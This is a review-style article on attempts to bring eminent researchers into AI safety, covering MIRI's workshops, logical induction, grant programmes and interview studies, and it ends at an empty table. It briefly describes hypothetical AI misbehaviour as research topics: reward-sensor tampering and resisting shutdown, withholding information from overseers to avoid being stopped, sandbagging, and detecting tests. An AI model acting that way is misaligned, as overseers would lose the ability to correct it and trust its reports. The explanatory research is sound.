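# Outcomes of efforts to bring eminent established researchers into AI safety

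## What was being attempted, and what would count as success

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because a system can maximize the reward it is trained on without doing what its designers wanted. The company DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games by rewarding it for points, and the program played many of them very well. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay on the plans of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky considered what a far more capable system trained in the same way might do outside a game. It could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always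 reads maximum, then stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. The system might still look safe in testing, because such tampering would take more skill and more access to the world than a test allows.

In 2012 few people worked on AI safety, and most of them were young and outside universities. The best-known group was the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, California. In early 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned from public outreach to mathematics. One problem it studied was how a program that rewrites its own code can trust the rewritten version. Thirty-five researchers took part in its workshops in 2013. MIRI's *2013 in Review* records that almost all were under 30 and that only three held a faculty post at the rank of assistant professor or above. MIRI wanted more experienced people because they know the related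 results and formal tools, which research tactics tend to work, and how to write for referees. Raw ability was also a consideration. In a conversation on MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, one participant favoured technical problems partly because they attract abler thinkers than strategy research does.

Credibility mattered at least as much. The institute's representatives told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that their two biggest endorsers were probably the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, neither of whom had made his name in science. A year later Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, published a long critique. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he argued that an organisation making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. Karnofsky (2016)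 later explained that he felt unqualified to judge the ideas himself, so the lack of support from people with relevant expertise was his most important data point. Most outsiders are in the same position, including officials who cannot check a proof about self-modifying programs and have to rely on who vouches for it.

Recruiting a senior professor could also bring in doctoral students, a laboratory, colleagues and a university affiliation. MIRI, by comparison, had five full-time staff at the end of 2013, one of them a researcher. When Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it expected the centre to make AI safety easier to learn about and to take up as a career. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream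 machine learning.

Jared Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had more modest expectations of eminent researchers when he discussed recruiting physicists with Karnofsky in the spring of 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016), he thought senior physicists might attend a conference on AI safety and lend the subject credibility with junior people, but would probably not change fields themselves. He also doubted that a research agenda, a body of papers and some credible supporters would convince scientists, who have seen other subfields win advocates with results that later proved false. The two remarks are slightly in tension, but together they suggest that a famous name is most persuasive to people who are poorly placed to judge the work, such as students, journalists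 and officials.

### Routes and outcomes

An eminent researcher, in what follows, is someone with a major prize, a full professorship or comparable standing earned in other work before turning to AI safety. That leaves out people who made their names inside the field, such as MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also leaves out the Kaplan of 2016. Such researchers have come in by three routes:

- Courted by an organisation: an institute, funder or individual approaches the person with the aim of drawing them into AI safety. The logician Hannes Leitgeb, for example, visited for the first day of a MIRI workshop in 2013.
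- Hired by a company: the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson went to work on alignment at OpenAI in 2022.
- Self-converted: the person publicly changes their mind about AI risk, and changes their work because of it, without a recruiter. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn the public.

What came of it falls under four heads:

- Technical work is a theorem, method, experiment or system that addresses a safety problem and that others can check or use. Aaronson's example is watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-generated text so that someone holding a key can recognise it later.
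- Field-building means founding institutes, raising money, training students and giving a subject standing so that others can work on it, as Russell did with the Berkeley centre.
- Advocacy covers speeches, interviews, open letters, testimony and advice meant to change opinion or policy. Hinton's interviews are the best-known case.
- No lasting change: the person declines, or looks in and goes back to other work. In 2016 a few high-profile researchers, whom Open Philanthropy's staff took for likely sceptics, declined even a conversation.

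The routes overlap. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, recounts that OpenAI's offer to Aaronson, which he accepted, came after readers of his blog had asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, by September he had instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the Berkeley centre.

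One person can have several outcomes. Tsimerman is both a founder and an advocate. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, made the case for his subject to the readers of *Time*. Russell already had at least two outcomes when his centre opened, because he had founded it and was also promoting the field. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, introduced him then as co-author of the standard AI textbook and an increasingly strong advocate for safety research.

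Whether these efforts succeeded depends on what each organizer wanted. MIRI wanted theorems, and MIRI (2013) thought it could get them from people who did not share its worries, since any mathematician with the right background can work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they think it matters to society. As evidence it cited the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had read and commented on a draft result within hours of its posting, though commenting on a draft falls short of changing what one works on. By the end of the year MIRI reported that exposure to its problems had led to less independent research than it had hoped, and that people who treated the problems as safety problems made more useful progress than people who treated them as interesting puzzles. Theorems from mathematicians indifferent to safety still count as technical work, but in MIRI's experience they tended not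 to be quite what it needed.

Open Philanthropy aimed to build a field. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the funder's early work, from 2015, as building institutions and supporting pipelines of talent. The funder also set a test for Russell's centre in advance, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that one or more of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good. These criteria measure field-building, so the centre could meet them without producing a useful theorem.

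No organisation recruited Hinton, so none set a target for him. The fair measure of an advocate like him is what changed in opinion and law, which a count of papers would not measure.

### Why the record is hard to read

The best-known cases of eminent scientists turning to AI safety are a poor sample. Newspapers report on a laureate who resigns with a warning, but there is no record of a professor who reads a little about AI safety, attends a dinner and returns to number theory. Karnofsky warned of a similar bias in his 2012 critique, where he wrote that people evaluating a new charity tend to compare it with organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones.

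Confidentiality makes outcomes harder to measure. Early in 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI and machine-learning researchers for a conversation and spoke with 25, all in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) brought leading builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, but the organisers kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. People probably spoke more freely as a result, but outsiders can't count how many left unpersuaded.

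A list of names did become public. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports more than 70 signatories that January, among them Russell, Thomas Dietterich, who was president of the main American AI society, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. Signing a letter takes a minute, so the list is weak evidence about anyone's later work. Counting only the visible cases therefore makes recruitment look more successful than it was. It also tilts the mix of outcomes towards advocacy, which is by nature more public than technical work such as proving a lemma.

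The second difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened had the person not been recruited or not changed course. Russell's centre is an unusually favourable case, because Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money. The grant therefore probably did cause the centre to exist, at least at that date, but it did not cause his interest. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Elon Musk for a research programme, according to the institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015). Open Philanthropy chose him because he seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. When a funder selects people who are already moving into the field, its results will look good even if its funding did little to change their course.

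Kaplan told Karnofsky that scientists tend to apply for grants that let them carry on with much the same projects. He said they rarely change focus because of a grant, though he thought tens or hundreds of millions of dollars might be enough to change it. Similarly, Colbourn notes that Huawei hired four Fields medallists, and all four continued in areas very close to their earlier research.

Colbourn proposed a direct test of whether money alone can move a Fields medallist into alignment. He wanted a prestigious fellowship to offer people such as the mathematician Terence Tao something like $5 million for a year on alignment, and he argued that someone should at least try it. He took the idea privately to people and organisations in a position to run it, but none would, so the question is still open. Aaronson's move is partial evidence at best, because although Colbourn thought a serious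 offer looked like all it had taken, he also noted that Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time. Hardly anyone counts the mathematics or computer science that would be lost when such people move into alignment.

The third difficulty is that research may take years to prove useful, and some of it never does. Karnofsky observed that philanthropy has often taken very long to pay off, especially when its main contribution was helping a field grow, and he regarded a twenty-year horizon as urgent by that standard. The work he was funding in 2016 has had ten years to pay off. MAISI will not begin its first research semester until January 2027, so its research cannot be judged yet. Early signals may also be scarce, because the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

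In a passage that Colbourn quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of judging alignment work is close to fatal for the idea of paying geniuses to do it. He said that people who became eminent where results quickly prove right or wrong may do worse where feedback is slow, and that neither they nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad. Cases can test the first claim, but the second, if true, undermines most early verdicts, including hostile ones.

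### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Workshop records give names, dates and the papers that followed. The hosts wrote most of these records, which tend to stop when the workshop ends. Grant cohorts and interview rounds are better in one important respect, because they start from a list of people, which makes it possible to count those who refused or gradually dropped out.

Case histories can establish the order of events, such as whether a researcher became concerned about safety before receiving funding for it, or took a safety job before proving a relevant theorem. But they rely heavily on people's later accounts of their own motives, and a single case has no control group. Counting output across many researchers gives proportions, but their accuracy depends on which researchers are included and what counts as technical work. For advocacy, surveys and experiments can measure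 whether a warning changes opinion, but it is much harder to show that a particular scientist's testimony led to a particular law. Comparing a productive researcher with a similar one who produced little comes closest to an experiment, but there are few good pairs.

A case history on its own mostly supplies hypotheses. Where a cohort points the same way, the hypothesis deserves some weight.

### Main events, 2012 to late 2026

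- November 2012: first MIRI research workshop
- 2014: Future of Life Institute founded; Max Tegmark among the founders
- 2–5 January 2015: Puerto Rico conference
- 11 January 2015: open letter on robust and beneficial AI
- August 2016: Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley; Stuart Russell
- January 2017: Asilomar conference on beneficial AI
- June 2022: Scott Aaronson to OpenAI
- March 2023: open letter for a pause in training the largest AI systems
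- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google; one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI
- January 2025: first International AI Safety Report; Yoshua Bengio, chair
- June 2025: launch of LawZero; Yoshua Bengio
- Summer 2026: Fields Medal for Jacob Tsimerman
- September 2026: Mathematical AI Safety Institute; Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch

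## Records of the early workshops for mathematicians, 2012 to 2020

MIRI's workshops began as an experiment with four people. From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky met Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, to work on how a program could reason about its own reasoning. They produced a theorem, and MIRI (2013) later counted the meeting as the first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. Five more workshops followed in 2013. The April workshop ran for three weeks and had 12 participants, five of whom stayed throughout. The other four lasted a week each and drew eight to 13 people.

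MIRI's own list, *Research Workshops*, has 25 events between April 2013 and July 2018, excluding one duplicate entry. Five were in 2013, one in 2014, six in 2015, nine in 2016, three in 2017 and one in 2018. Some early workshops lasted a week, but no event after May 2014 ran for more than three days. The workshops were on logic and decision theory until late May 2016, when MIRI began a short series on topics such as transparency and robustness. It held its first workshop on machine learning that August. The last event on the list was a weekend for research interns from MIRI and from Russell's centre at Berkeley.

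The list does not include MIRI's summer fellows programmes or the later AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning skills). The workshops were four-day camps where mathematicians and computer scientists who might be interested in the subject could learn about it and meet each other.

The list has mistakes that matter to anyone counting participants. Its entry for April 2013 repeats the eight names from July, although 12 people came in April. The entries for April and November 2017 give the same ten names, which is possible but looks like a copying error. The list goes from the seventh logic workshop to the ninth. For four workshops in the summer of 2016 it gives only institutions and a total, so nobody can trace those participants.

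Even a complete list of participants would omit the people who turned MIRI down. The closest figure to a denominator is in the 2013 review, which reports that MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. MIRI had judged 60 of them promising so far, with 47 still to process. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. But these people chose to apply. The most useful figure here would be the number of senior people who declined an invitation from MIRI, and it does not appear in the records.

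### Trusting a successor

Much of the early work concerned self-modifying programs. Suppose a program takes an action only once it has proved, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the action achieves its goal. It could build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, but first it should be able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. For any action A, it needs to prove that if the axioms prove that A achieves the goal, then A does achieve the goal.

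Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this nearly useless. Write T for the axioms and □P for "T proves P". By the theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So the program can prove that the successor's conclusion about A would be correct only where it could already have proved that conclusion itself. If T proved □P → P for every statement P, including 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

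Qiaochu Yuan, who had been to an earlier workshop, gave roughly this explanation when Timothy Gowers asked what Löb's theorem had to do with AI. One reader objected that being able to prove something is different from finding something useful to prove, so a successor that searches better might still be worth building. The objection has some force, and Yuan's toy model ignores search. But the proof of Löb's theorem is constructive. Anyone who has a proof of □P → P can convert it into a proof of P, so in the toy model the parent has already done most of the work it would have handed over.

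A system can prove the soundness of a weaker one. That offers a way out for one generation, but a chain of successors would then have to trust less and less mathematics. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post on the November 2012 result, describes Christiano's attempt to escape by replacing proof with probability. He and the others showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided that it knows them only approximately. If P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does:

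a < P(φ) < b implies P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system can make the interval arbitrarily narrow but can never determine the value exactly, and this imprecision blocks the usual liar paradoxes. To MIRI, this seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to use in reasoning about itself.

The April 2013 participants improved on this and found a second use for Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician then at the search company Quixey, had been studying programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Löb's theorem shows that a program that cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with a copy of itself, even though the two might seem to get stuck waiting for each other. The July participants studied how a reasoner might come to believe a true universal claim, such as "every even number above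 two is the sum of two primes", by checking more and more cases. They proved that a probability distribution built to learn in this way can end up giving zero probability to true statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that...".

The relevance of this work to real systems was open to dispute even then. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself after proving the rewrite to be an improvement, meets the same obstacle, according to a reply under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, so the problem was not specific to MIRI's own constructions. Nobody has built a capable AI system on that design, though. In a 2016 document that Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI writer conceded that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. The writer argued that any general AI will still have to manage uncertainty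 about things it lacks the time to deduce, and that humanity is unlikely to make such reasoning reliable without understanding it in principle. This argument will not persuade readers who think engineers can make systems safe by testing and correcting them, and most of the theorems' value depends on who is right.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published the best-known result, the theory of logical induction, in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't help someone who hasn't computed the millionth digit of π estimate the chance that it is a 7. The sensible estimate is about 10%, and logical induction explains why.

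The construction is a stock market in which each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A separate process gradually produces proofs. A trader is any efficiently computable rule for buying and selling at the posted prices. On each day, the trader has a net worth in each possible world consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

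Under this condition, a logical inductor's price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" must settle near 10% for digits it cannot yet compute. If the price stayed at 5%, a very simple trader could buy every such share and, over thousands of digits, profit without limit while risking only a limited amount. The same argument applies to any pattern that an efficient program could detect. Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, which shows that logical inductors exist.

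Andrew Critch, one of the four colleagues, presented the work to logicians at the University of Pennsylvania that November (Critch 2016, *Logic and Computation Seminar*). He said the algorithm learns to trust itself, meaning that it assigns high probability to its own predictions being accurate. This is a weaker form of what was needed to solve the Löb problem. The work counts as technical in the sense used here, but it is far from a safe self-modifying program. Its guarantees are asymptotic, with no useful date by which the prices become good, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting.

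### Who came, and who stayed

Fifteen of the 35 researchers at the 2013 workshops had a doctorate: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one joint doctorate in philosophy and computer science. Three of the 35 were women. When MIRI asked first-time attendees how happy they were to have come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10, but this is little evidence of what they did next. Affiliations are more informative, because they show that some people moved.

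| Participant | First listed workshop and affiliation | Later affiliation on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2012, UC Berkeley | OpenAI by November 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | July 2013, recent PhD, UC Berkeley | MIRI by November 2016; UC Berkeley by November 2017 |
| Benya Fallenstein | July 2013, University of Bristol | MIRI by May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | September 2013, Quixey | MIRI by May 2015 |
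| Nate Soares | December 2013, Google | MIRI by May 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015, UCLA | MIRI by October 2016 |
| John Baez | December 2013, UC Riverside | none |

(The table leaves out the unreliable entries for April 2013 and April 2017, so one or two people may have started earlier than it shows.)

"Logical Induction" has five authors, three of whom, Garrabrant, Critch and Soares, first came to a workshop from outside the organization. None of the three was an established professor. LaVictoire is listed at 14 events between September 2013 and March 2017, more than most staff members. Will Sawin, a young mathematician at Princeton, came in July and December 2013 but is on no later list, so being early in one's career was not enough by itself to keep someone attending.

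The workshops were a poor test of whether eminent researchers are worth recruiting. MIRI's first stated aim was to find researchers it could hire full-time. A doctoral student or a programmer might well take such a job at a small non-profit in Berkeley, but a tenured professor with students has much more to give up. There were also so few senior participants that their failure to stay could easily be due to chance.

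The way MIRI presented its work was another obstacle. The top researchers whom MIRI's director wanted as collaborators most often complained to him that the work was not formal enough, or that it would take more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. A student who hopes to join the field may put in that effort anyway. Gowers's question about Löb's theorem suggests that even a curious Fields medallist couldn't easily see the point of the problem from its statement.

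### John Baez

Baez is the clearest case of an established scientist in these records, and he seemed a very promising recruit because he was already looking for a new direction when MIRI's circle met him. A few years before the workshop, he had decided to give up his usual subjects, quantum gravity and higher category theory (an abstract study of structures and the maps between them), and had begun interviewing people to help him work out what to do with the rest of his career. One of them was Yudkowsky, who argued that Baez should not be spending his effort on environmentalism. When a reader of the interview assumed that Baez had dismissed this argument, Baez replied that it had helped him decide against environmentalism in the usual sense.

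In December 2013 Baez joined 12 others in Berkeley for a week-long MIRI workshop. The participants tried writing up their results on the spot rather than months later, and *Results from MIRI's December workshop* lists seven short papers. It recommends starting with Baez's blog post, which introduced the workshop's two main themes. A few months later, *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014) described these as scientific induction in mathematics and Löb's theorem. Baez's post about Löb's theorem, written during the workshop, also drew a question from Gowers. Baez therefore brought MIRI the attention of other mathematicians, which a graduate student could not have done.

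Baez does not appear on the list again. More than a decade later, in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez 2025), he wrote that he avoids working on AI, partly because he instinctively dislikes hot topics and partly because people mainly use AI to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. In the comments, he welcomed the British government's decision to fund work on safety and thought that good mathematicians would improve the work's chances of success. But he was pessimistic, because safety seemed to be losing out to the race to build AI quickly.

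That summer about 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They hope to use mathematical models and proofs to build a "gatekeeper" that checks what a powerful AI system proposes before anyone acts on it. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) described the gathering and explained why he had stayed out of the programme. He saw three options for someone whose mathematics might do harm: nudge it towards good uses, avoid powerful applied mathematics altogether, or develop it and let the consequences play out. He rejected the third as irresponsible and wavered between the other two. He chose to develop mathematics for software that models epidemics.

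Baez's mathematics reached AI safety through other people. The techniques he had worked on for assembling large models out of smaller ones helped to inspire David Jaz Myers's theory of systems, which Baez expected to play a big role in the British programme. His former student Brendan Fong runs the Topos Institute, whose UK branch gets most of its money from the same agency. Neither connection seems to owe anything to the week in Berkeley. Baez has no papers on alignment, and any assessment of his influence on the field would have to credit category theory rather than MIRI.

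His doubts have, if anything, grown stronger. In *Interview with Micah Zarin*, Baez (2026) regretted not saying in an interview that current AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs are using it to extract money from everyone. These complaints are about who benefits from AI now, whereas MIRI worried that nobody would be able to control it later. A person can hold the first concern strongly without wanting to spend a career on the second.

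### The interest in Terence Tao

Some people in AI safety most wanted to recruit Terence Tao, the Fields medallist at UCLA. The idea of paying him $10 million to work on alignment for a year started as a joke on the forum LessWrong, but some readers began to take it seriously. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he came to them wanting to work on the problem, but that every adviser he had asked had told him money cannot get people at that level to work on things that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already verified extensively that this approach doesn't work particularly well for university professors. If so, this is the most relevant evidence MIRI ever gathered on the question, but Yudkowsky gave no figures. It would be useful to know how many professors there were, what MIRI offered and how they replied.

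Forum members disagreed about whether Tao would be useful. Supporters argued that the best mathematicians can be far more productive than average ones, that they became famous by opening new areas, and that alignment theory is close to existing mathematics. Sceptics replied that the field was short of people who could tell which questions mattered, a skill that a career in pure mathematics does not obviously train. One commenter complained of hearing about Tao several times a year for no stated reason except that he is famous for being clever. Others worried that if dozens of strangers emailed him, he might reasonably infer that something odd was going on and become harder for a serious organisation to reach. A more modest proposal was a sabbatical scheme, with no conditions attached, for any world-class mathematician, physicist or theoretical computer scientist.

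Tao has been seriously approached at least once. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has described a future stage at which developers might pause work on performance and bring in the world's best scientists to analyse their systems, perhaps even to prove things about them. He said he had talked to Tao about this and told him it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. He did not report offering Tao a job or say how Tao answered.

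Tao has publicly shown interest in a different area of AI, the use of computers in mathematics. In June 2023 he moderated panels at an online workshop that followed one on machine-assisted proofs. A LessWrong user wondered whether someone could use the event to interest him in alignment, and another pointed out that nobody could approach him in the hallway because the event was online.

### MIRI's own verdict

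The 2013 review was cautiously positive. MIRI judged that it had published about as much technical research that year as in all previous years combined. It also judged that Yudkowsky alone, counting his unpublished work, had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than the institute and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders cannot check that comparison. If it is right, five workshops and 35 researchers added less than their organisers might have hoped, although it compares one year of work with twelve.

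The institute has since given up research as its main route to safety. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, when it turned to warning about the race to superintelligent AI. These dates slightly overstate the period of research focus, because the 2013 review records that most of the institute's effort between 2006 and early 2013 went into outreach. The change of course means that the workshops did not lead to the theory of safe AI that MIRI set them up to develop.

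Defenders of the workshops can say that the events found people. One reviewer of AI safety charities valued the later computer-science workshops as a way into the field for technically talented researchers, whom he saw as one of its main shortages. Christiano went on to OpenAI and by early 2025 was at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. Critch is now a co-founder of Tsimerman's institute. A sceptic on LessWrong had objected years earlier that MIRI was attracting few AI researchers and that mathematicians were unlikely to have much influence on how companies built AI, but Christiano's career is a fair answer to the second objection.

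It is harder to say whether the workshops deserve the credit. Christiano was one of the original four, so no earlier workshop could have led to his involvement, and Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on and off since before 2010. The case for crediting the workshops is stronger with Soares, a Google employee who used MIRI's list of recommended mathematics courses to prepare. The 2013 review states that he could not have attended a workshop that year without the list. He joined the staff and helped write the logical induction paper. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book warning the public about superintelligence, and MIRI built much of that year's work around the book.

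## Grant cohorts and interviews: what happened when established researchers were approached in numbers

MIRI's records leave out the people who turned it down. Grant competitions and interview studies are more useful here because funders can count their applicants and interviewers can write to the same people again months later. They still miss many refusals, since people who apply for a safety grant have already decided that safety work is worth doing if the funding is sufficient, and researchers who answer a stranger's email are probably friendlier than those who don't.

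### The 2015 grants

The first large grant competition drew on the $10 million that Elon Musk gave Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute after its Puerto Rico conference. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to divide $6 million of this between projects and new research centres in a first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. 37 teams shared about $7 million for up to three years, and most were due to start by September 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* adds that the institute kept back $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising.

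Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that almost 300 teams had applied, so about one in eight succeeded. The winners included established academics such as Stuart Russell, who received $340,000. Two others, Thomas Dietterich and the roboticist Manuela Veloso, discussed the programme with Tegmark on American public radio, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). But Russell and Dietterich had both signed the open letter on AI research in January, before the institute had any grants to offer, so the money can't explain why they took an interest. Some of the money went to people who already worked on the subject. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 for her own project, which studies the future of AI.

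The proposals varied widely. One team wanted to teach AI systems to infer people's preferences from their body language, another to build a system that could explain its decisions, and a third to keep intelligent weapons under human control. The first two would have been respectable AI research even without any worry about catastrophe. This fits Jared Kaplan's remark that grants rarely change what scientists work on.

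The grants were also small. The largest was about $1.5 million, and the other 36 averaged roughly $150,000. Grace expected her award and another $8,700 from a different funder to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over. A typical grant could support a student or junior researcher for a while but could not replace a senior professor's other funding, so the grants were a weak test of whether senior professors would change fields for money.

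The 2015 announcements don't show how many winners were still working on safety five or ten years later. Anyone could check by comparing the public list of winners with their publications from 2020 and 2025, but they would need to define safety work in advance. Otherwise, a robustness paper that a professor would have written anyway might count as a success. The roughly 260 losing teams would make a good comparison group. Teams that narrowly lost had shown the same interest as teams that narrowly won, so if both groups were equally likely to be publishing on safety in 2025, that would suggest the grants paid for projects without changing careers.

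### Later calls for academics

OpenAI sought newcomers more openly through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice to its researchers gave the deadline as 18 February 2024 and illustrated the problem with an example: if an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, people will not be able to judge reliably whether it is safe to run.

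At those sizes, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants. OpenAI asked grantees for a short email every quarter and expected them to publish their results at the end, so their work should be traceable. The call is evidence only of what OpenAI wanted. Measuring its effect on academics would require the number of applicants, a list of grantees and some information about the grantees' earlier work.

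The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, has a much better public record. The government's notice for *The Alignment Project* invited researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". The project's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The fund opened with a little over £15 million, more than Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated at roughly $12 million. Later contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, raised the total to £27 million.

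The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records that officials shortlisted 101 of them, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications, a lower rate than in 2015. The average award was around £450,000, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range from £50,000 to £1 million. One grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years, partly on whether AI models can tell when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

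Several winners are established in other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT hold named chairs in economics and specialise in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people with private information and their own interests still produce a good outcome. About seven months after the first winners announced their awards, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) applied the theory to AI in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They treat an AI system as an agent whose preferences and abilities are hidden from its users, who want it to report honestly and then do as they ask.

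Their main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A model that can solve a hard problem can also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model cannot pass a test that is beyond it. So, as far as ability goes, the designer of the rules only has to stop strong agents from gaining by posing as weak ones. From this the three economists derive a revelation principle, under which the designer loses nothing by considering only rules that lead agents to tell the truth and obey. They also work out which policies such rules can achieve, and when several agents' beliefs about one another can help keep each one honest.

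This work by Bergemann and Morris is technical in the sense used here, and they are the kind of researchers funders hoped to attract with these calls. The work is preliminary, and its examples are stylised. Its practical value depends on whether trained AI systems respond to rewards and penalties as they assume. Bergemann and Morris applied their usual tools to a new question, which may be the most that funders can reasonably ask of senior academics.

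A second project is harder to classify. The Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so it might make training results easier to predict and steer towards safer models. The project will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which any AI company would want even if it didn't care about safety.

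Other grant winners were already working on AI safety. One grant went to LawZero, which Bengio founded to build safer AI. Not everything the grantees publish can be credited to the Alignment Project alone. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, also acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving.

It is too early to know who will stay. In March 2026 the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to its website. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist or physicist who takes on students for this work can't yet assume there will be money to keep them.

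### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers about the future of AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Gates wrote to them cold, paid them for their time and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes.

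Although researchers were selected at random, those interviewed were not a random sample. Gates later explained that the emails had deliberately not mentioned AI safety, which should have reduced one kind of bias, but that very few people replied and those who did tended to be friendly. Most interviewees were far from eminent. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only three were full professors. The median h-index was 8, meaning that the typical interviewee had about eight papers with at least eight citations each.

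Gates first asked the researchers whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs people do now, and then presented two arguments. In the first, someone asks an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express such wishes exactly in mathematics, so a highly intelligent system may pursue something its designers did not intend. In the second, the same AI predicts that its plans will fail if people shut it down. If people must approve each plan after reading a one-page memo, the AI can improve its chances by leaving out whatever might make them refuse. It could behave this way without a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

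Gates and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the answers the following year in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*. They also had answers to a short survey that Gates had sent to 86 of the interviewees five or six months after their interviews.

| Response | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
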